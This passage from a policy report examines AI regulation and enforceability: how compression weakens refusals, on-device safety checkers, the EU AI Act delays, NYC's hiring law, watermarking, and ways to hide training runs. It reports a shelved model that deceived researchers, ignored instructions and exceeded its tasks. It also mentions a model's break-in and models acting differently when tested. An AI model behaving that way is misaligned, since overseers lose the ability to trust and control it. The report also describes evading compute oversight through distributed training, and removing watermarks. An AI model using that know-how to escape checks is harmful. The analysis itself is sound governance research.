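A phone or a car may lose its connection when a model is needed, so developers run models on the device itself. Because the device has limited memory and power, they shrink the models to fit. A model normally stores each weight in 16 bits, so 3 billion weights take 6 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to one of 16 values reduces this to 4 bits per weight, or about 1.5 gigabytes in total. Another method, pruning, removes some of the weights.

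Compression usually lowers average scores only slightly, but many individual answers can change. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites work in which rounding changed 5% to 13.6% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. If 6% of answers become wrong and 5% become right, accuracy falls by one point even though 11% of answers have changed. A clinic that has learned which questions its program handles badly would have to learn this again after compression.

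Compressing a model can change its refusals much more than its quality. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of six small models and various storage formats. In nine of them, quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Two popular 4-bit methods accounted for seven of the nine. A company that checked only the quality of its compressed model would probably have approved all nine.

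However, compression does not always weaken refusals. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. In one kind of test, one model's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. In another, a second model complied with fewer attempts to defeat its safeguards (34.8%, down from 45.0%), but it also refused more harmless requests that looked similar. The third model showed no significant change.

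To find the cause, Kaya changed the weights at random by as much as the rounding had. These random changes had almost no effect on average, but reversing the actual rounding errors reversed their effect. So the outcome depends on the particular errors in each copy, and nobody can predict it from the number of bits. Testers also need to ask each copy many questions, because even 8-bit rounding, which barely changed the overall rates, changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual requests.

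Very strong compression is riskier. Developers can also compress the KV cache, a model's store of calculations about the conversation so far. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Google's open model Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% of a set of harmful requests with the cache uncompressed, 73.1% with it at 4 bits and only 13.4% at 2 bits. Even at 4 bits, another model answered a fifth of the requests it had refused without compression, although its overall refusal rate fell by only about two points.

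Better methods can recover some of the safety lost in compression. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, found that no single method was always best at 4 bits, but one family of methods did best at 2 bits. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that every method it tested weakened safety, and proposed a repair that brings a compressed model's behaviour back towards the original's. If such repairs work widely, small devices will be able to run compressed models with less loss of safety.

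A data centre can run a separate safety model alongside the main one, but a phone may not have enough memory for both. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current safety models have 1 to 9 billion parameters and take seconds per check on an ordinary processor. At 4 bits per parameter, a safety model with 8 billion parameters would need about 4 gigabytes, more than twice as much as an assistant with 3 billion.

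Smaller safety models exist, but they have limits too. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes one for agents that operate phone apps. The model can read only a short stretch of text at once, so it keeps a running record of what the user has authorised and what the agent has done. On a high-end phone chip it took a median of 4.7 seconds, slightly less than a large model in the cloud. That delay may be acceptable before a payment, but a car at 100 km/h travels 130 metres in that time. *LiteLMGuard* (2025) describes a much faster filter, which took 85 to 290 milliseconds on three phones but reads only the user's request. Phones can therefore run some safety checks, but not yet the kind that a data centre can run.

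### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a firm allows 60 trillion FLOP for each question to its customer-service assistant. It can spend this on a larger model, on longer reasoning or on a second model that checks everything the first one writes. Let *M* be the size of the main model and *K* the size of the checker, both in billions of parameters, and let *T* be the number of tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, and ignoring the cost of reading the question, the budget requires

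(*M* + *K*) × *T* = 30,000.

The firm could choose any of these:

| Choice | Main model (billion parameters) | Tokens | Checker (billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 30 | 1,000 | None |
| Longer reasoning | 10 | 3,000 | None |
| Larger model with a checker | 26 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Longer reasoning with a checker | 6 | 3,000 | 4 |

The checker uses 13% of the budget when the main model is large and the reasoning is short, but 40% when the model is small and the reasoning is long, because the checker must process every extra token.

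Whether the checker is worth having depends on what the firm gives up for it. If the main model makes dangerous mistakes at a rate *e*₀ without a checker and *e*₁ after the firm has shrunk it to pay for one, the checker reduces the mistakes that reach customers only if it catches more than

1 − *e*₀/*e*₁

of them. Say the 30-billion model makes dangerous mistakes in 2% of answers and the 26-billion model in 2.2%. The checker then needs to catch only 9% of them. But if the 6-billion model makes them in 5% of answers, even with longer reasoning, a checker that catches half still lets through 2.5%, which is worse than the large model alone.

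A rule that fixes one of these quantities can lead a firm to change another in a way that increases risk. If the law requires a checker, the firm may shrink the main model or cut its reasoning to about 880 tokens. If the law requires at least 3,000 tokens of reasoning so that monitors have more to read, the firm can run a main model of only 10 billion parameters, and may drop the checker to keep the model even that large. A cap on refusals would tempt the firm to make the checker more lenient. A limit on dangerous mistakes that reach customers would leave the firm free to find the best combination, but measuring those mistakes takes a great many trials when they are rare.

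The firm can also avoid the dilemma by running its checker only on questions that a probe flags. If the probe used almost no compute and flagged only 5.5% of questions, as in Anthropic's system, the checker would take up the equivalent of 0.22 billion parameters on average instead of 4 billion. That would leave 29.8 billion for the main model, nearly the whole budget. But a probe has to read the model's internal numbers, so a firm that rents access to another company's model depends on that company to provide one.

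Finally, the firm could spend more. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, the figures used earlier for training, a million of these questions would cost about $83, and a full checker on top of the 30-billion model would add $11. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training, but even at ten times the price, the checker would cost about $110 per million questions. For a firm like this, the fixed budget is more a business choice than a technical limit, whereas a phone's memory is much harder to extend.

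### What OpenAI gave up

Money matters less when a company cannot get enough chips. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its Astra model had used up its spare capacity. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was at the same time discussing a voluntary safety pause with staff and hoped to coordinate it with rival laboratories. A company that slows down alone is the only one to lose customers, although its competitors also benefit from a safer industry.

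OpenAI nevertheless gave up a release voluntarily that month. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In tests it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. These faults matter most when a model works unsupervised, and the ability to do so was this model's main selling point.

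The decision shows that a leading company will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety, but it is weaker evidence that companies would do so whenever safety required it. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new flagship to sell, and by the start of December AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Withdrawing a company's only competitive model would cost far more. OpenAI also set the standard itself and could lower it.

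### Compliance costs for small firms

Ordinary high-risk systems under the EU AI Act need little compute, but their providers have to pay for risk management, documentation, record-keeping and sometimes an outside assessment. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in added costs per system. The estimate applies to systems already covered by product-safety and quality-management rules, such as many medical devices. A company that makes hiring software usually has no procedures for meeting such rules to build on, so it would pay more.

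Estimates of compliance costs vary widely. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The combined upper estimate, about €14,500, is below the bottom of the range that Mills reports.

The cost a firm can bear depends on its sales. The EU defines a micro-enterprise as a firm with fewer than ten staff and normally no more than €2 million in annual turnover. A cost of €40,400 is about 2% of turnover for a firm at the top of that range. For a start-up with sales of €300,000, it is over 13% and could exceed the year's profit. The cost per customer varies even more, because much of the work is the same however many copies a firm sells. It is about €40 with 1,000 customers and €4,040 with ten.

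A regulator or trade association could lower these costs without lowering the standard by publishing model documents and test procedures that thousands of firms could use. The Act already allows small firms to submit simplified technical documentation. Exempting small firms altogether would leave the risk in place, since a two-person company can sell its hiring program to an employer with 100,000 applicants.

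## What makes a rule unenforceable

A small firm may call a rule unenforceable because it can't afford to obey, an inspector because offenders are too hard to catch, and a campaigner because the harm continues even though everyone obeys. These complaints need different remedies. A rule can fail in at least five ways:

1. No one can comply. A law might, for example, order a developer to recall every copy of an open-weight model.
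2. No one can detect a breach. An outsider can rarely tell whether a company's summary of its training data leaves something out.
3. Avoidance is cheap. A company can make a minor change to its product or procedures and fall outside the rule.
4. The regulator lacks staff or standards. Breaches are there to find, but nobody looks, or inspectors have no agreed way to judge what they find.
5. The rule misses the risk. Every company obeys, and the harm continues.

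### Why missing the risk is a different kind of failure

Consider a company that cares only about money. It can spend *C* on complying or *A* on avoiding the rule, or it can break the rule and risk a penalty *F*. If its chance of getting caught is *d*, breaking the rule costs it on average

*d* × *F*.

A company complies with a rule only if compliance costs less than both avoiding the rule and the expected penalty for breaking it, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. If compliance is impossible, no amount of spending will achieve it. If breaches are undetectable, the chance of detection stays close to zero however many inspectors the regulator hires. An understaffed regulator also has a low chance of detecting breaches, but more funding would raise it. If avoiding the rule costs less than complying with it, the company has no financial reason to comply.

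All four of these problems reduce *k*, the share of companies that comply. Now let *t* be the share of the harm that the rule would prevent if every company complied. If the companies that comply are typical of the rest, the rule prevents a share of the harm equal to

*k* × *t*.

Better enforcement can raise *k* but not *t*. A speed limit of 200 km/h outside a school would be easy to enforce, and hardly anyone would break it, but it would protect almost no children, and more police would not change that. Such a rule is ineffective. Calling it unenforceable wrongly suggests that the government should improve enforcement, when the legislature has to rewrite the rule.

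This report examines the claim that rules written without regard to compute, data and deployment *cannot be enforced*. A rule that companies obey but that achieves nothing is not evidence for this claim, even though it is a bad rule.

### Fuller on demanding the impossible

Roman lawyers held that no one can be obliged to do the impossible. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known modern version of this idea in *The Morality of Law* (1964), where he describes a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. For example, Rex issues commands his subjects cannot obey, and his officials ignore the rules he has announced. Fuller argues that a system that fails completely in any of the eight ways is not a legal system.

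Fuller considers the defence that impossible demands can stretch people, as when a good teacher asks pupils for more than they can do. The teacher can then praise the pupils for how far they got. But when someone breaks an impossible law, an official must either punish a person who had no choice or overlook the breach, which teaches everyone that the law will not be applied as written. The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act came close to making an impossible demand when it required training data to be "free of errors", which would have let inspectors punish whichever developer they liked.

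Fuller accepts that there is no sharp line between the very difficult and the impossible. The same legal duty can be reasonable for one company and impossible for another. For example, a company required to remove one person's data from a trained model within a month can comply if the model is small enough to retrain overnight, but not if it takes two months to train.

Fuller's list of eight failures also supports treating a rule that misses the risk as a separate case. One of the failures is a gap between announced rules and what officials do, which covers the understaffed regulator. None of them is that a law serves its purpose badly. Fuller thought his requirements were largely neutral about a law's aims, so a clear, feasible and consistently applied rule can satisfy all of them and still do no good.

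### Technical and institutional feasibility

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues ask two questions about proposed AI rules in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford-led paper written around the time of the US executive order of October 2023. They ask whether companies can comply with a rule at all, and whether compliance would be likely to reduce the harm much at a feasible cost. They think legislators often neglect the second question. For example, they doubted that restricting language models would do much to prevent biological weapons when controls on laboratories and suppliers might do more. Models have since become much more capable in biology, but the question is still worth asking of any rule.

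Under one definition, a rule is technically feasible if engineers have agreed methods for carrying it out. A rule can fall short in three ways. The technology may not exist, as with a reliable watermark for text. A goal such as fairness may have several technical definitions that conflict. Or the technology may exist but force a trade-off, as when protecting people's privacy makes discrimination harder to detect. A requirement that every AI system explain its predictions arguably runs into all three problems, because explanation methods work poorly on modern systems, experts disagree about them, and some make the system less accurate.

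Missing technology, conflicting definitions and trade-offs are not equally serious problems for enforcement. Missing technology can make compliance impossible. Conflicting definitions make it impossible only if the law demands all of them at once, and a legislator can solve the problem by choosing one. A trade-off does not prevent compliance, because a company can obey a rule that makes its product less accurate, although the rule may be unwise.

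Institutional feasibility is the government's capacity to develop a rule and put it into effect. When Guha and colleagues wrote, no US agency was well placed to audit AI systems, and relying on private auditors meant trusting them to be independent and accurate. Guha and colleagues set aside political feasibility, which is whether a legislature would pass a rule or a regulator could withstand pressure. That keeps their analysis manageable, but politics matters a good deal in the cases below.

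### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

Few employers appear to have posted audits or notices. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The 267 employers with openings in the city accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the study. The investigators spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, then asked the employers to correct any errors.

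The figures look like mass disobedience, but they don't establish it. If a share *u* of employers use a tool that the law covers, and a share *k* of those comply, the share that post an audit is

*u* × *k*.

When an employer posts nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has no duty under it. About 5% of the employers in the study posted what the law required, which would mean full compliance if only 5% used a covered tool, but only about 10% compliance if half did.

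Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls their discretion "unfettered". According to *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes*, an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips, the law covers a tool only if it plays the predominant role in a decision. An employer can therefore have a recruiter look at each score alongside the application and conclude that a human made the decision. This takes little effort, and it may even reduce the risk if the recruiter really does reconsider. If the recruiter approves whatever the program suggests, the employer's legal position changes but the risk stays the same.

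Ignoring the law can also be cheap. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year of use could cost about $547,000. But an employer that sees a 1% chance of getting caught expects to pay only about $5,500, which may be less than the price of an audit and legal advice. Posting an audit is also risky, because rejected applicants can use a bad result in a discrimination suit. Consumer Reports notes that not complying may look like the less risky choice.

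In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law. It found that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", that complaints were mishandled and that compliance checks were inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the responsible agency had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers had disclosed nothing.

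*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a software company's blog, reports that the agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. The agency had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, operators routed three correctly. If applicants don't know that a program has assessed them, few will complain, so the agency could not take the low number of complaints as a sign that employers were complying.

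Better staff would still have had no standard to apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules specify what an audit must report but leave much else to the auditor, including how to get access to the program, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The law also only partly addresses the risk, because Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer that finds a large disparity to do anything about it, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. An employer could audit its program every year, publish the same bad result and be in full compliance. Most of the audits in the 2024 study met the usual US rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. But employers with worse results had good reason not to post them, so the published audits are weak evidence about hiring programs in general.

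Employers can comply with Local Law 144. They can hire an auditor, and the city's rules allow test data where an employer's own records are too thin. The law failed because it was easy to avoid, breaches were hard to detect from outside and the agency did little to look for them. But it did not fail completely. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using the tools even without enforcement, which suggests that companies are not always as calculating as those in the model above.

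The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, which include more proactive checks. State legislators have proposed bills that would close the gap in coverage and let applicants sue. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### The EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems before companies had to comply, mainly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission had asked for them in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act's final text appeared, but the standards bodies missed both of their 2025 deadlines and published the first standard only in October 2026.

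By then the EU had changed the law. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the amendment on May 7, 2026. Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the EU voted on June 29, according to its *Voting result* (2026). A European Parliament research briefing says both institutions adopted the amendment on May 29, but the official record gives the later dates. The presidents of both institutions signed the law on July 8, and it entered into force on July 27, six days before the rules for hiring software and other listed uses were due to apply.

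The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones those rules by sixteen months, to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. According to the preamble, the reasons include the late standards and delays in setting up the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules, and keeping the original date would have risked a significant and unjustified increase in costs.

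This is a clear case of a regulator without staff or standards. Some companies could still have complied, because a company may meet a requirement in its own way and document how, instead of following an official standard. That takes more work and leaves more doubt about whether an inspector will agree. A large medical device company could probably have managed, but a start-up with one hiring program would have had to guess what an inspector would accept.

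The delay also makes the rules easier to avoid. A system already on the market when they begin to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, and the exemption also covers further copies of the same model. A company could therefore sell its hiring program to one customer in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to others for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Because most software needs regular updates, the exemption may matter less for hiring programs than for equipment that stays the same for a decade.

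Critics disagree about what the EU should have done. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that a later deadline does not reduce those demands. Digital rights groups worried instead that people would have to wait longer for protection.

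Raposo is right that delay alone fixes nothing. But if the main problem was missing standards, extra time is a sensible remedy as long as the standards bodies use it to finish them. They produced only one in the first three and a half years, which is not encouraging, and companies will need time to apply the others before December 2027.

### The duty to mark AI-generated content

The AI Act also requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can detect it. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take account of cost, the state of the art and the limits of each type of content. The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2.

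Marks differ in how much they can survive. The simplest is metadata, a label stored in the file alongside the picture or text. It can carry a cryptographic signature, which makes it hard to forge, but a screenshot doesn't copy it and many websites remove it. A watermark made of tiny changes to an image's pixels can survive ordinary compression and some cropping. But someone can often remove it by adding noise to the picture and having another model clean it up.

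Text is harder to mark because it has no pixels to adjust. In one common method, software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each new token, then makes the model more likely to choose from one half. Ordinary text takes about half its tokens from the favoured halves. If marked text takes 70%, a 200-token passage contains about 140 favoured tokens instead of 100, and fewer than one in 100 million ordinary passages of that length would contain at least 140. But a marked 20-token reply contains about 14 favoured tokens instead of 10, and about 6% of ordinary replies of that length contain at least 14. The method also can't do much to change the choice of words where only one next word is right, as in a quotation.

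Rewriting the text weakens the mark. If only a share *s* of the excess of favoured tokens survives, a checker who wants the same confidence needs a passage longer by a factor of

1/*s*².

If only a quarter of a watermark's signal survives editing, detection requires 16 times as much text, or 3,200 tokens instead of 200. A long report may therefore still be recognisable after heavy editing, but a rewritten social media post is not. Detectors that rely on writing style instead of a watermark are a poor substitute. Guha and colleagues cite research in which such detectors were biased against non-native English speakers.

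The Commission's first draft of a code of practice on marking, from December 2025, was based on the view that no single technique is enough. Providers who joined would combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, and keep fingerprints or logs of their output where necessary. A fingerprint is a stored summary of an item that lets the provider recognise it later even without a mark. Providers would also offer a free tool for checking content. Joining is voluntary, and according to the 2026 regulation, such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of compliance.

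Because the rule requires only what is "technically feasible", no provider has to do the impossible. An inspector can also test compliance without access to the company's secrets, by generating a few hundred items, making ordinary edits to them and running the provider's own detector. The weak point is that a provider and an inspector may disagree about how much robustness is feasible, and the code does not settle this. The problem is a shortage of standards, which experience should reduce.

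Even if every provider complied with a duty to watermark AI output, much of the harm that worries people would remain. A student or advertiser who does nothing to hide the watermark is easy to identify, but a fraudster can rewrite the text, remove the mark from an image or use an open-weight model with watermarking switched off. In some image generators, switching it off has meant deleting a line of code. The original provider may have obeyed the law in each of these cases. Inspectors can enforce the duty against providers, but it is mostly ineffective against determined deceivers.

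The regulation takes a similar approach to a more serious harm. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. If a system has other purposes, its provider breaks the law only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The preamble ties "adequate" to the state of the art, so a provider that keeps up with good practice need not guarantee that no user will bypass its safeguards. Inspectors have more to argue about than they would under a flat ban, but the rule avoids Fuller's dilemma.

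### Finding training runs that nobody declared

A rule that developers must report training runs above a compute threshold is easy to understand, and any company able to train at that scale can afford to file the report. The difficulty is detecting when a developer reports too low a figure or doesn't report a run at all.

Erben and colleagues consider several ways to check a developer's reported compute. A regulator could compare two estimates from the developer, make its own from the electricity used, or ask the cloud company that rented out the chips. Honest estimates of the same run can differ by a factor of two, so a developer that used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold, might pass as imprecise. A tenfold error would be much harder to explain.

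One proposal for detecting unreported training runs is that cloud companies identify their large customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering, and that regulators keep a map of large computing clusters. Satellite images and energy records could help find clusters missing from the map. But about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to depend on other governments or apply its law abroad. Employees may be a better source of information, and EU law already protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the EU's AI Act.

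Regulators could also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. This is a weak check because developers keep finding ways to get the same scores with less compute, so a surprisingly good model might come from a hidden training run or from a more efficient training method.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures from developers, with no independent technical way to verify them. Some tools are ready. Cloud companies keep billing records, and software has identified AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy. The customers in that test weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who are. Chips that securely count their own operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread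 widely. In general, the survey found that the tools an international treaty would need most are the furthest from ready.

A developer might also avoid using a large cluster. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a company that spreads one training run over many small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100 chips, and connects them by ordinary broadband. The sites train separate copies of the model and only occasionally combine what they have learned. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, allowed about two years for each run:

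| Training compute reached (FLOP) | Rule it would break | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute for an equally good model in one data centre (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | A proposed international ban | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Of these rules, only the proposed ban would forbid a developer from training at all. To break the EU or California law, a developer would have to train a model and leave the run undeclared.

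Rahman concludes that current monitoring leaves an enforcement gap that is expensive to exploit now but growing. The last column suggests that the gap in present law is narrower than this sounds. A company that hid a 10^25 FLOP run in this way would get a model about as good as one it could train openly with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold and free of the extra duties. The cheapest run on Rahman's list that beats an open run of 10^25 FLOP needs 625 sites and $441 million of hardware. Rahman considers the quality measure too pessimistic, because it penalises the small, heavily trained models that developers often prefer for their low running costs. Even so, few companies would spend that much to avoid writing a safety report, though evading a ban at 10^24 FLOP would be much more tempting.

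Time is a further obstacle because a six-month run completes only about a quarter as much computation as a two-year run on the same hardware. A developer in a hurry would therefore need at least four times as many sites to pass the EU threshold, which would involve more people who might talk about the run. The largest real training run of this type used only 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold, so the larger figures are extrapolations.

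Monitoring internet traffic would not stop an evader from spreading a run across sites, because each site needs less than 40 megabits a second, well within what many households have. Rahman has more confidence in tracking the chips. Spreading out a run wastes computing power, so the evader needs more chips than usual and has more to hide from a register of chip owners. Rahman thinks a register would make these runs detectable again if combined with inspections of suspicious sites and rewards or protection for whistleblowers.

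Undeclared training is a failure of detection, but how serious it is depends on the rule. A company has little reason to cheat if crossing a threshold only triggers paperwork, but it would have a strong reason to cheat under a strict limit on training. Enforcing such a limit would also require much better monitoring than any government has today.

### When engineering was to blame

Better technology would have done little to prevent the failure of Local Law 144. Employers know whether they use hiring software, and the city could have required each of them to say so, including those that considered themselves exempt. A false statement would then have been a breach in itself, and inspectors would have had a list to check. Fixing the remaining problems, for example by training staff to route phone calls, required money and management.

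The EU's delay was partly technical, because standards writers have to choose tests for accuracy, robustness and bias in fields where researchers still disagree. But legislators also set the dates without knowing when the standards would be ready, and national governments were late with the administrative task of setting up authorities. The Act allows the Commission to write its own specifications when standards are late, but these weren't available in time either.

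Politics also influenced the response. Haynes, a professor of public policy, writes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the changes reflect a growing debate over how to balance innovation, competitiveness and public protection. A Parliament more worried about discrimination might have kept the original date and accepted a difficult first year.

Engineering better explains the limits of watermarks. Neither drafting nor funding will enable the method described above to mark a 20-token reply dependably, and no current technique produces a mark that survives every rewriting. Legislators recognised this when they wrote the duty, so these limits reduce what the rule can achieve but do not make it unenforceable.

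Hidden training runs are hard to police for both technical and political reasons. Secure metering on chips and proofs of how a developer trained a model need years of research. A chip register and a team of inspectors don't need that research, but they do need money and the cooperation of the countries where the chips are. Some governments would regard foreign control over their computing as an attack on their sovereignty. Even if secure metering worked, those governments would still have to require it.

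## Must a rule respect engineering limits? The argument and the replies

Legislators can wait for engineers to build tools such as secure chip metering, or they can pass a law that assumes the tools will arrive. The argument for waiting has four steps, each open to a serious objection. The first is that risk depends on compute, data and deployment. The second is that a rule works only if its target tracks the risk, people can obey it and someone can check that they do. The third is that a rule written without regard to these factors fails one of those tests, and the fourth is that nobody can therefore enforce it.

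### What else risk depends on

Two companies could train identical models on identical data and sell them to the same customers, yet one company could be more dangerous because it guards its weights badly or punishes staff who report problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. His examples include how carefully a developer trains a model and whether the developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

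A defender of the first premise can reply that most of these choices are about compute, data or deployment. Safeguards use inference compute, and holding a model back is a decision about deployment. But Anthropic overlooked a break-in by one of its models for about seven months because its first search left out a set of transcripts, which was a management failure. The premise is therefore true but incomplete, because a rule about how a company runs itself can reduce risk without referring to compute.

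### Laws that moved the limit

The second premise is that people must be able to comply, but it doesn't specify when. In 1970 the US Congress passed the Clean Air Act amendments, which no carmaker could obey at the time. They required a 90% cut in carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel from new cars by the 1975 models, and in nitrogen oxides by the 1976 models. Congress based the figures on what it thought public health needed rather than what engineers could do. Carmakers faced fines of up to $10,000 per car, so a company that sold a million illegal cars could owe $10 billion.

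The law let a carmaker ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for one extra year if it had tried in good faith and the technology was not available. Several companies asked in 1972, and the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused. They sued, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back to him in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*. The court expected the companies to show that the technology was unavailable, but it also expected the agency to defend its method for predicting that they could comply.

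The judges reasoned that an unnecessary delay of the standard would mean somewhat dirtier air for a while, but wrongly refusing a delay might stop much of the industry from selling cars. The government would probably relax the standard before that happened. Such a last-minute change would have hurt Ford, which seemed to have made more progress than its rivals.

Ruckelshaus granted the extra year in April 1973 and set interim limits, which were stricter in California. Carmakers fitted most of their 1975 models with catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Congress and the agency then postponed the full standards several more times. New cars generally met the original limit for unburnt fuel in 1980 and for carbon monoxide soon afterwards, while Congress loosened the limit for nitrogen oxides. The carmakers had been largely right that they needed more time, but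 they would have had little reason to hurry without a deadline.

Several conditions helped. Inspectors could measure grams of pollutant per mile with a standard test. Chemists already knew that a catalyst could clean exhaust, so the remaining problem was to make one that was cheap and durable. Suppliers such as Corning and Engelhard stood to make money if the catalyst worked, and no large American carmaker could give up its home market. Because lead ruins the catalyst, the government also required many petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974.

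California later tried the same approach with fewer of these advantages. In 1990 it required zero-emission cars to make up 2% of the largest carmakers' sales in 1998. It dropped that target in 1996, mainly because batteries were not good enough.

Some AI safety measures meet the conditions. A tester can count how many attacks get past a filter on dangerous questions, and Anthropic made its own filter far cheaper to run without a legal deadline. A law could reasonably require firms without such filters to adopt them, or set chipmakers a deadline for secure metering. But requiring that a model have no hidden aims would be like requiring a 90% cut in a gas that nobody can measure, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

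A missed deadline may also do more harm with AI than it did with exhaust. Congress could keep extending its deadlines because another year of ordinary exhaust was tolerable, but another year of a model that helps strangers make pathogens might not be. Legislators who rely on a future invention therefore have to decide in advance what happens if it doesn't arrive. With that addition, a weaker form of the second premise holds, which is that people must be able to comply by the time the duty applies.

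### When nobody can show that a system is safe

A government can also respond to doubt by forbidding release until the developer resolves it. Any company can obey such a rule by keeping its model off the market, so Fuller's objection to impossible laws doesn't apply. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the draft federal SAFE AI Act, takes a mild version of this view. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes her as saying that developers should be able to prove they have "done their homework" before their most powerful systems are in wide public use.

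Medicines are regulated this way. Until 1962, a new drug could go on sale in the United States unless the Food and Drug Administration objected by a deadline. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad, Congress made approval compulsory and required companies to prove that a drug works. Trials in people commonly take six or seven years, and about nine in ten of the drugs that enter them never reach the market. The wait can harm patients, and in the 1980s people with AIDS protested that they would die before new drugs were approved. The agency then created faster routes to approval, but some drugs approved this way later turned out not to help.

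Aviation regulators also put the burden on the manufacturer, but they accept evidence other than tests. Butler and Finelli calculated that no feasible amount of testing could show flight software was reliable enough, so regulators examine how the company designed, wrote and checked it. This works only if the regulator pays close attention. US officials left much of the approval work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

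A general-purpose model is harder to approve than a drug, which is meant for a particular disease at a particular dose, or an aircraft, which has a flight envelope. If the law had required confident proof that a model has no dangerous aims, it would probably have kept Anthropic's July 2026 models off the market. METR found the company's evidence far from adequate for such proof, even though METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low.

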